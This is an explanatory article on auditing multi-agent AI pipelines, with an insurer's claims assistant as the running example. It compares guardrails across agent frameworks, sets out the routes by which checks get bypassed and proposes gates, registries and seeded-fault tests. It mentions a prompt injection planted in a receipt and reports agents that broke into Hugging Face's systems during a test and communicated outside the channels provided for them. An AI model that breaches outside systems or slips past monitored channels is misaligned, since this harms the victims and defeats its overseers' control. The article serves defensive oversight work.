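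In OpenAI's *Run Config* (June 2026), the developer can close both gaps by attaching guardrails to the whole run instead of to an agent. These guardrails check the initial input and the final output, whichever agent writes it. They don't check anything in between, and they cover only runs that the application starts with that configuration.

Each new message from the customer normally starts a new run. If the application sends her second message straight to the claims agent, that agent is the first in the run, so its input guardrail runs and the triage agent's doesn't. A run-level input guardrail would cover both messages.

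A handoff can also spread private data, because the new agent takes over the conversation history (OpenAI, *Running agents*, May 2026). Tool guardrails don't apply to the handoff, but the developer can set a filter that edits what the new agent receives. A filter set on one handoff overrides the run's general filter. If the insurer's general filter removes medical details, and a developer later adds a handoff with its own filter for shortening long conversations, the medical details will reach the new agent unless the new filter removes them too.

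### When the guardrail runs

In OpenAI's *Guardrails* (March 2026), an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have used tokens or called tools before the guardrail flags a problem. If a receipt contained a planted instruction to pay a different account, the agent could send the payment order before the check finished. A single setting turns on blocking mode, in which the agent doesn't start until the guardrail has finished.

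Output guardrails always run after the agent has finished, so they have no parallel mode. An insurer that wants to withhold letters until they pass the guardrail has to turn off streaming to the customer or buffer the text in its own software.

If an output guardrail crashes, the application can rerun it from the saved state of the run without calling the model again, but if an input guardrail crashes, the application has to start a new run. In parallel mode, the first run may already have placed a payment order, so the second could pay the customer twice unless the bank rejects duplicates.

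A guardrail can run at the right time and still test for the wrong thing. One example in the March documentation is meant to stop a support agent from doing math homework, but its condition is reversed, so it blocks every request that isn't homework. The November documentation has a correct version. Both versions would pass an audit that only checks whether a guardrail is present.

### Pausing for approval

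For actions such as cancellations, OpenAI also offers *approvals*. When an agent calls a tool that needs approval, the run pauses and the application receives the pending call and a saved state. A person or an automated policy then approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes. Unlike an agent-level guardrail, an approval works after a handoff and inside a sub-agent that the orchestrator called as a tool.

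Approvals suit the payment order, but they can't hold it until the final audit, because a paused run can't write the letter. To hold the order that long, the insurer would still need the payment queue described earlier.

OpenAI also offers a ready-made GuardrailAgent (documentation from October 2025). It checks for prompt injection before and after each tool call, and runs other checks, such as one for personal data, on the agent's input and output. When a tool check fails, GuardrailAgent by default blocks that call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user.

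### Google's callbacks and plugins

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has two ways to add checks. A *callback* is a function that runs at a fixed moment, such as before a tool call, and the developer attaches it to a single agent. A *plugin* is a set of callbacks that the developer registers once. According to ADK's *Plugins* (November 2026), it applies to every agent, tool and model call under the same *runner*, the program that executes the agents. If the insurer added a fifth sub-agent, a plugin would cover it from its first run, without the developer having to attach each callback again.

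ADK plugins can run checks at most of the points that OpenAI's guardrails leave out. The insurer could check a delegation just before the sub-agent's model reads it, and a return just after the model writes it. This partly answers El Yagoubi and colleagues' complaint that frameworks lack internal checks, since ADK provides a place to run an auditor but the developer still has to supply it.

Choosing where to put the final audit is harder, because two of the callbacks that run at the end can't stop a bad letter. One runs after the whole run is complete and can't change the result. The other runs after an agent finishes and, according to ADK's *Types of Callbacks* (August 2026), can add to the agent's output but not replace it. Comments in that page's sample code wrongly describe it as replacing the output. If the insurer used this callback to correct a letter, the customer would receive the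 wrong letter followed by the right one.

The event callback is a better choice because it runs on each piece of output before the user receives it and can override the contents. Since one run can produce several pieces, the auditor has to identify the final response.

The order of plugins also affects which checks run. In Python, ADK runs each callback in the order the developer listed the plugins and stops at the first one that returns a value, also skipping the agent's own callback at that point. If the insurer lists a plugin that reuses stored answers before one that checks requests to the model, the check doesn't run when there is a stored answer. Listing the check first prevents this.

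ADK includes several plugins that developers can register. One screens user input and model output with Google's Model Armor service. Another signs each stored tool call and runs the tool only if the signature is valid. This protects against tampering but doesn't show whether an amount in the call is right. The signing plugin also doesn't check tools that run as steps in a fixed workflow.

### Microsoft and Amazon

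Microsoft's Agent Framework uses *middleware*, code that wraps around an operation and can inspect its input and output. Microsoft describes three types (February 2026), which wrap an agent's run, a tool call or a request to a model. According to Microsoft's documentation from March, agent middleware can also modify the agent's result, so it could correct a sub-agent's return before the orchestrator reads it. According to a Microsoft page from May, when one agent calls another as a tool, each delegation is a full run of the second agent. Middleware around the sub-agent should therefore see both the delegation and the return.

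Foundry, Microsoft's hosting service, has its own checks on tool calls and tool responses. According to Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (October 2026), these checks are still in preview, so Microsoft offers no service guarantee and doesn't recommend them for production. Agents built with Foundry's hosting libraries send traces to a monitoring service by default, so the insurer would have a record of each run from the start, but that record wouldn't stop a payment. Microsoft also says that customers remain responsible for their agents' business effects and for evidence that the whole system behaves correctly.

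Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails check the prompts a model receives and the responses it writes. AWS acknowledges that they don't check the values in tool calls, and recommends adding validation at the tool. In a pipeline, delegations and returns are text that one model writes and another reads, so the guardrails could check both if the operator applied the guardrails to either model.

### Where each framework can run a check

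The table shows what a developer can set up, not what runs by default. The dates are those of the documentation.

| Framework | Delegation | Sub-agent return | Tool call | Final response | Does a new agent inherit the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK (March–November 2026) | Only through a custom function tool | Only through a custom function tool | Yes, for function tools with a guardrail | Yes | Run-level checks of the initial input and final output: yes. Agent guardrails: no. Tool guardrails: yes, if it uses the same tool |
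| Google ADK (August–November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the event callback | Plugins: yes, under the same runner. Callbacks: no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (February–May 2026) | Yes, with agent middleware | Yes, with agent middleware | Yes, with function middleware | Yes, with agent middleware | Unclear |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (undated) | Yes, as model text | Yes, as model text | No | Yes, as model text | Unclear |

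If it's unclear whether a new agent inherits a check, the insurer can repeat the earlier test and see whether a check that rejects everything stops the new agent. An inherited check may not suit the new agent. For example, a plugin that checks for wrong sums would run on a new agent that books flights, but it wouldn't detect a flight booked for the wrong day.

### Products with a check already in place

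Some finished products include an auditor, not just a place to add one. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has Auto-review, and Claude Code has the two-stage classifier described earlier. Both mainly check actions, which makes sense for software that can delete files. But the check comes with the product, and OpenAI warns that applications built on its Agents SDK don't automatically inherit Auto-review.

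Allianz's Project Nemo, described earlier, has an audit agent as its last step before a person decides on the payment. That person should also have the sub-agents' outputs, in case the audit agent's summary leaves something out.

Microsoft describes a business assistant, generalized from its customers' systems, whose orchestrator decides whether each question is within scope before delegating any work. The sub-agents can use confidential documents to inform an answer but must not reveal them. A permitted question can still lead to an answer that quotes a confidential document, so a system like this also needs to check the response.

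### Gaps that a setting can't close

Developers can close most of these gaps with a setting or some extra code. The gaps that are harder to close involve tools that the framework or its provider runs. OpenAI's tool guardrails don't apply to *hosted tools* such as web search, file search and the code interpreter, or to the built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands or edit files.

Approvals are another way to check calls to the built-in tools. An application can reject a call to OpenAI's computer, shell or file-editing tools before it runs, and the run settings include a message for rejected calls. An auditor could make these approval decisions automatically.

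Hosted search has no equivalent setting. Suppose the policy-terms agent uses OpenAI's web search to check whether a treatment is covered, and includes the traveler's name and diagnosis in the query. A tool guardrail can't stop that query. The developer can prevent the leak by filtering the name and diagnosis out of the model's input before each call. If the agent needs those details, the insurer has to replace the hosted search with its own function tool and attach a guardrail to it.

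## How does audit coverage stay complete when agents are added?

If the travel insurer has set up its checks correctly and then adds an agent to the claims assistant, the old checks still run, but some of the new agent's work may not pass through any of them. The insurer will notice the gap only if its measure of coverage includes that work.

### Three kinds of coverage

A single percentage can hide the gap, because "coverage" can mean three things:

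- *Response coverage* is the share of delivered responses that received a verdict before delivery.
- *Output coverage* is the share of agents' outputs that fall inside an audited region, meaning that some auditor had them as evidence when it gave a verdict.
- *Side-effect coverage* is the share of side effects that an auditor checked before they happened.

In the Lisbon claim, the agents write nine messages (four delegations, four returns and the letter), and there is one side effect, the €150 payment.

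| Check | Responses | Agents' messages | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final audit of the letter alone | 1 of 1 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 1 |
| Final audit with the returns | 1 of 1 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 1 |
| Final audit with all nine messages | 1 of 1 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 |
| The same, with the payment queued until it passes | 1 of 1 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 |

Response coverage is 100% in every row, so the insurer cannot infer the other two columns from it. It also cannot infer response coverage from those columns, because an insurer could check every payment order and still send every letter unaudited.

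None of the three shows whether the verdicts are right. An auditor that approved everything could score 100% on all of them.

### More agents, more links, one exit

If every agent can message every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1) directed links, because each can write to *n* − 1 others. The claims assistant has five agents, counting the orchestrator, so it would have 20 links. A sixth agent would bring the total to 30.

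The number of links grows more slowly if every message goes through the orchestrator. Each sub-agent then has one link to the orchestrator and one back, so adding a sixth agent raises the total from 8 to 10. But in the claims assistant, all the agents can also read and write the claim file, so any agent can still pass information to any other.

All letters can still leave through one exit when the insurer adds agents, so a single check there can cover every response, as long as nobody gives a new agent its own way to reply. Two more checks, one in the software that carries the messages and one on the claim file, would cover all the links without the need for 30 auditors, although each new agent would give the auditors more to read.

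### A check that nothing can bypass

Designers of shared computers had a similar problem in the 1970s. A program that decides who may open a file is of little use if another program can read the disk directly. Their answer was the *reference monitor*, a component that handles every attempt by a user or program to reach stored information. The concept goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). A reference monitor must always run, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

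*Complete mediation*, a design principle from 1975, expands on the first requirement. The system must check every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance, and must reliably identify the source of each request. Designers should be wary of reusing an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since.

An auditor that runs on a language model can't meet the third requirement, because nobody can verify that it will always give the right verdict. The insurer can instead separate the auditor from the gate that enforces its verdicts. The gate can be a short piece of ordinary code that holds each letter until the auditor approves it. People can verify code that simple, so the insurer can be confident that every letter is audited, even though the auditor will sometimes be wrong.

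### The translation agent

Suppose the insurer wants to answer Portuguese-speaking customers in their own language. A developer adds a translation agent and connects it with a handoff. The orchestrator writes the letter in English and hands the conversation to the new agent, which translates the letter and replies to the customer directly.

A customer in Porto claims €90 for meals after a 10-hour delay. The policy covers only delays of more than 12 hours, so the orchestrator drafts a refusal. The translation agent leaves out the Portuguese word for "not", and the customer reads that the insurer will pay her.

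The insurer had attached its output check to the orchestrator. Under the framework rules described earlier, such a check runs only if its own agent produces the final output. The translation agent now produces that output, so the check doesn't run on the Portuguese letter or even the English draft.

The insurer's coverage figure may not reveal the problem. Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 letters a month, 800 of them in Portuguese. If it counts only the orchestrator's letters, it finds 9,200 letters and 9,200 verdicts, and reports 100% coverage. The true figure is 92%, because the Portuguese letters have no verdicts and were also left out of the total.

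A quick fix is to have the orchestrator call the translation agent as a tool and then send the translated letter, so that the output check runs again. This returns response coverage to 100%, but the auditor now has to judge Portuguese. If one of its rules searches for English phrases such as "we cannot pay", the detection rate for these letters falls.

### Other ways around a check

Many other bypasses come from code that developers may not think of as part of the pipeline:

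- **Error messages.** If the calculation agent times out, the application might send a standard text saying that payment is on its way. No agent wrote the text, so no agent's check runs.
- **Fallbacks.** When the main model is unavailable, the application may switch to a simpler pipeline that has no auditor. The auditor can fail too, and a developer may have decided to send letters unchecked until it recovers.
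- **Caches.** A stored answer about the excess may have passed its audit before the policy terms changed. This is the kind of reused approval that complete mediation warns against.
- **Streaming.** The customer may read the text before the auditor has finished.
- **Background jobs.** A nightly program that reminds customers about missing receipts starts its own runs. Checks that belong to the chat application's configuration don't apply to them.
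- **Agents created at run time.** According to OpenAI, its frontier models can decide to launch a small number of sub-agents to share out a task. No developer is there to attach a check to each one.

### One audited exit

The most direct remedy is to put the gate at the delivery channel, where it works in four steps:

1. The pipeline passes the finished letter to the gate.
2. The gate sends the letter and its evidence to the auditor.
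3. The gate stores the verdict with a *hash* of the letter, a short code computed from the text, much like the checksum described earlier.
4. Just before sending, the gate computes the hash again. It releases the letter only if the hash matches an approved one.

The last step catches changes made after the audit. If the auditor approves the English letter and the translation agent then translates it into Portuguese, the hashes differ and the gate holds back the translation.

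This works only if no other software has the passwords for the insurer's email and chat services. A translation agent with its own email access could bypass the gate. Payments need their own gate in front of the bank, which could be the payment queue described earlier. Error messages and reminders should also go through the exit, though the insurer could approve a fixed text once and have the gate match its hash after that.

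The gate should send only approved letters, so it holds any letter that has no verdict. A mistake in the gate will then delay some good letters, but customers will soon complain. If the gate instead sent everything except rejected letters, a mistake might let bad ones through for months before anyone noticed.

The gate can't detect a wrong verdict. It also can't check the medical file that one agent sends to another, because the file never reaches the exit. Since every letter depends on the gate, no letters go out when it fails.

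### Checks that come with the runtime

The insurer can cover what happens before the exit by attaching checks to the *runtime*, the program that runs the agents and carries their messages. Every agent that runs there then gets the checks automatically, as with the Google plugins described earlier.

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) applies this idea to tool calls. A wrapper between each agent and its tools hashes the inputs, runs the tool and hashes the result. A separate service then signs a receipt containing both hashes, the tool's name and the time. Without the signing key, nobody can forge a receipt or change one unnoticed. Small auditing programs compare the receipts with a file that sets out what the agent may do.

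According to Gupta, the service rejects any action that lacks a receipt, so an agent can't act undetected. That holds only if agents can't reach outside systems except through the wrapper. If the calculation agent can run code on a machine with open internet access, it could contact the bank without going through the wrapper. The insurer would have to block that route in its network settings.

The auditing programs also run in parallel with the agent to save time, so they may read a receipt after the payment has been made. The insurer would then have a record of every payment, but its side-effect coverage could still be zero, because a payment order counts as covered only if it receives a verdict before the wrapper passes it on.

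A receipt also can't show whether a payment was correct. It contains a hash of the payment order, which can prove that nobody altered the stored copy, but an auditor needs the order itself to check the amount. The paper's measurements are less useful than its design because they are inconsistent. For example, the text gives a false alarm rate below 7%, while a table gives 9%.

### A registry that refuses unknown agents

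The runtime also needs a *registry*, which is a list of approved agents, and it starts only the agents on that list. Each entry can record the agent's version, its tools, its checks and whether it may write to customers. In the translation case, the developer would have had to register the new agent and state that it replies to customers. A rule could then block the entry until it included an output check.

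The insurer can register templates for agents created at run time. The orchestrator may start as many copies of a template as it needs, but each copy gets the template's tools and checks, and no more permissions than the orchestrator has.

To find agents that run somewhere else and were never registered, the insurer has to compare the registry with other records. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) tells auditors to obtain a full inventory of components, including agent frameworks, and to compare it with the service registry, deployment files and diagrams of network traffic. The insurer can also check the model provider's bill. If it shows usage on an access key that no registered agent uses, something unregistered is running.

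Even this comparison can miss an agent inside a tool. If a developer changes the policy search so that a language model summarizes the results, the registry still lists it as a search tool. The comparison may also miss a change to an agent that is already registered. The insurer can reduce that risk by treating any edit to an agent's instructions or model as a new version that needs approval.

### Identifiers that connect the records

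To calculate output coverage, the insurer has to know which messages belong to which response. The usual method is to put the same identifier on every record of a run. OpenTelemetry's conventions include fields for an agent's ID, name and version and for the conversation. But they require the conversation ID only "when available", so a trace can follow the standard and still have records that are hard to connect. Documentation from Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires the conversation ID on every record in a conversation and recommends a unique name for each agent.

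Identifiers are useful only if other software can read them. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, from the developers of the web publishing system Drupal, describes tags that connect an agent's calls with those of its sub-agents. Each tag starts with a prefix that every dashboard has to interpret itself. Nobody had documented the prefixes or taken responsibility for them, and one update introduced a prefix that no existing dashboard could read, so dashboards would not have shown those connections even though the tags recorded them.

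Using the shared standard would help, but it is still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry also tells developers of existing recording software not to switch to a newer version of the conventions by default. A translation agent built with a newer library could therefore use different field names from the older agents. Before releasing the new agent, the insurer should run a test claim and confirm that the agent's records link to those of the other agents.

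The runtime should add the identifier, because a model may copy it incorrectly. In the tests described earlier, only about half of the details agents passed on matched the originals.

An identifier only connects records that exist, so an agent that records nothing doesn't appear in the trace. Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. With a 10% sample, the insurer can estimate its output coverage but can't say which messages an auditor read before a particular letter went out. It should keep every verdict, even if it samples everything else.

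### Matching deliveries to verdicts

Once a day, the insurer can compare the letters it delivered and the payments it made with the verdicts it recorded. The list of letters should come from the email and chat services, and the list of payments from the bank, because a reply that bypasses the auditor may also be missing from the pipeline's own log, as the Portuguese letters were.

The table shows what the comparison might find on a day with 1,000 letters, if the insurer has no gate yet.

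| Result | Letters | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approved before delivery, same text | 940 | Normal operation |
| No verdict | 45 | The translation agent replied after a handoff |
| Verdict came after delivery | 10 | The application streamed the reply |
| Verdict was for a different text | 5 | Someone or something edited the letter after the audit |

Response coverage is 94%. If the insurer had counted every letter with any verdict attached, it would have reported 95.5%. Once the gate is in place, the last three rows should be empty, so the comparison also tests the gate.

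Matching finds the translation agent's letters within a day, but by then 45 customers have received them. Matching also can't detect wrong verdicts, or replies sent through a channel the insurer forgot to include. The insurer can look for forgotten channels by matching in the other direction, from customers' messages to replies. If several customers seem to have received no answer and none of them complains, an agent may be answering them through a forgotten channel.

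### Seeded faults before release

The auditor can check every response from a new agent and still fail to recognize some of the agent's mistakes. The earlier test, which uses a check that rejects everything, shows only whether a check runs. To test whether the auditor notices mistakes, the insurer plants some on purpose, called *seeded faults*.

For the translation agent, the insurer could prepare Portuguese letters with a missing "not", a wrong sum or a changed date. It would send them by every route the agent can use, including replies after a handoff, retries and stored answers. The letters should go to test addresses, and any payments to a test account.

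Testing one fault per route is usually enough to show whether the check runs there, because the same code normally runs each time. Measuring the detection rate takes many more faults. If the auditor misses a share *m* of faults, it catches all of *n* independent faults with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. An auditor that misses 14% of faults would still catch 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on 20 faults rules out only miss rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out miss rates above 5% takes a perfect score on about 60 faults.

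The insurer should repeat the test after later changes, not just when it adds an agent. OpenAI warns that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because production systems change quickly and people introduce gaps by accident. It is adding automated probes that regularly test whether the controls in its research systems work.

Seeded faults test the auditor only on mistakes that someone thought to plant. These may also be easier to spot than real ones, so the detection rate in the test is probably too high.

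### Channels that nobody built

The gate, the registry and the identifiers all depend on agents communicating through software the operator controls. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, each published a report on the incident that describes agents communicating outside the channels provided for them. The *n*(*n* − 1) formula counts the pairs of agents that could communicate, but not the channels each pair could use.

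OpenAI has since expanded its *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which software examines a model's tool use and the reasoning it writes as it works. The company says it aims to cover all workloads where the model is connected to tools. Earlier monitoring had focused on the company's own use of models for coding rather than on research workloads such as this test, so even perfect coverage of coding sessions would have missed the incident.

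OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It made that claim after studying the incident, so the monitoring may work less well on behavior OpenAI hasn't seen before.

An insurer that rents its models may not have access to their full reasoning. It can still monitor tool calls and limit which files and services more than one agent can write to, since agents can pass messages through any shared storage.

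### What standards and the law ask for

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, wrote its guidelines for auditors of companies that provide AI orchestration platforms. Among other things, it asks them to confirm that:

- the company logs every response that passes through the pipeline, with its route and the component that produced it;
- the logs connect each response to its input, and show which outputs the platform changed, filtered or rejected;
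- logs come from all active components, and the company adjusts what it logs when it adds a feature or integration;
- the logs stay complete when the system switches to a backup;
- changes to a model, workflow or security policy clear the affected stored answers.

A company that met all of these would probably have logged the translation agent's letters, and so had the right denominator for response coverage. But logging a response doesn't audit it. A separate control asks companies to validate, filter, modify or block outputs "as necessary", which leaves them to decide which responses to check. The Cloud Security Alliance also asks companies to review what they log at least once a year. An annual review is too slow for an insurer that adds an agent every month, so the insurer should review what it logs as part of each release.

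Logging every letter creates a privacy risk, and the Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to look for ways to remove personal data from the logs. If the insurer stores a hash of the original letter with the redacted copy, it can still match the letter to its verdict.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide or use these systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

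The list of sensitive uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Handling travel claims doesn't seem to be on it, so the claims assistant is probably exempt from these duties. Even where these duties apply, the logging articles require records of what a system did, not a verdict on each response, so a company could comply with those articles and have a response coverage of zero.
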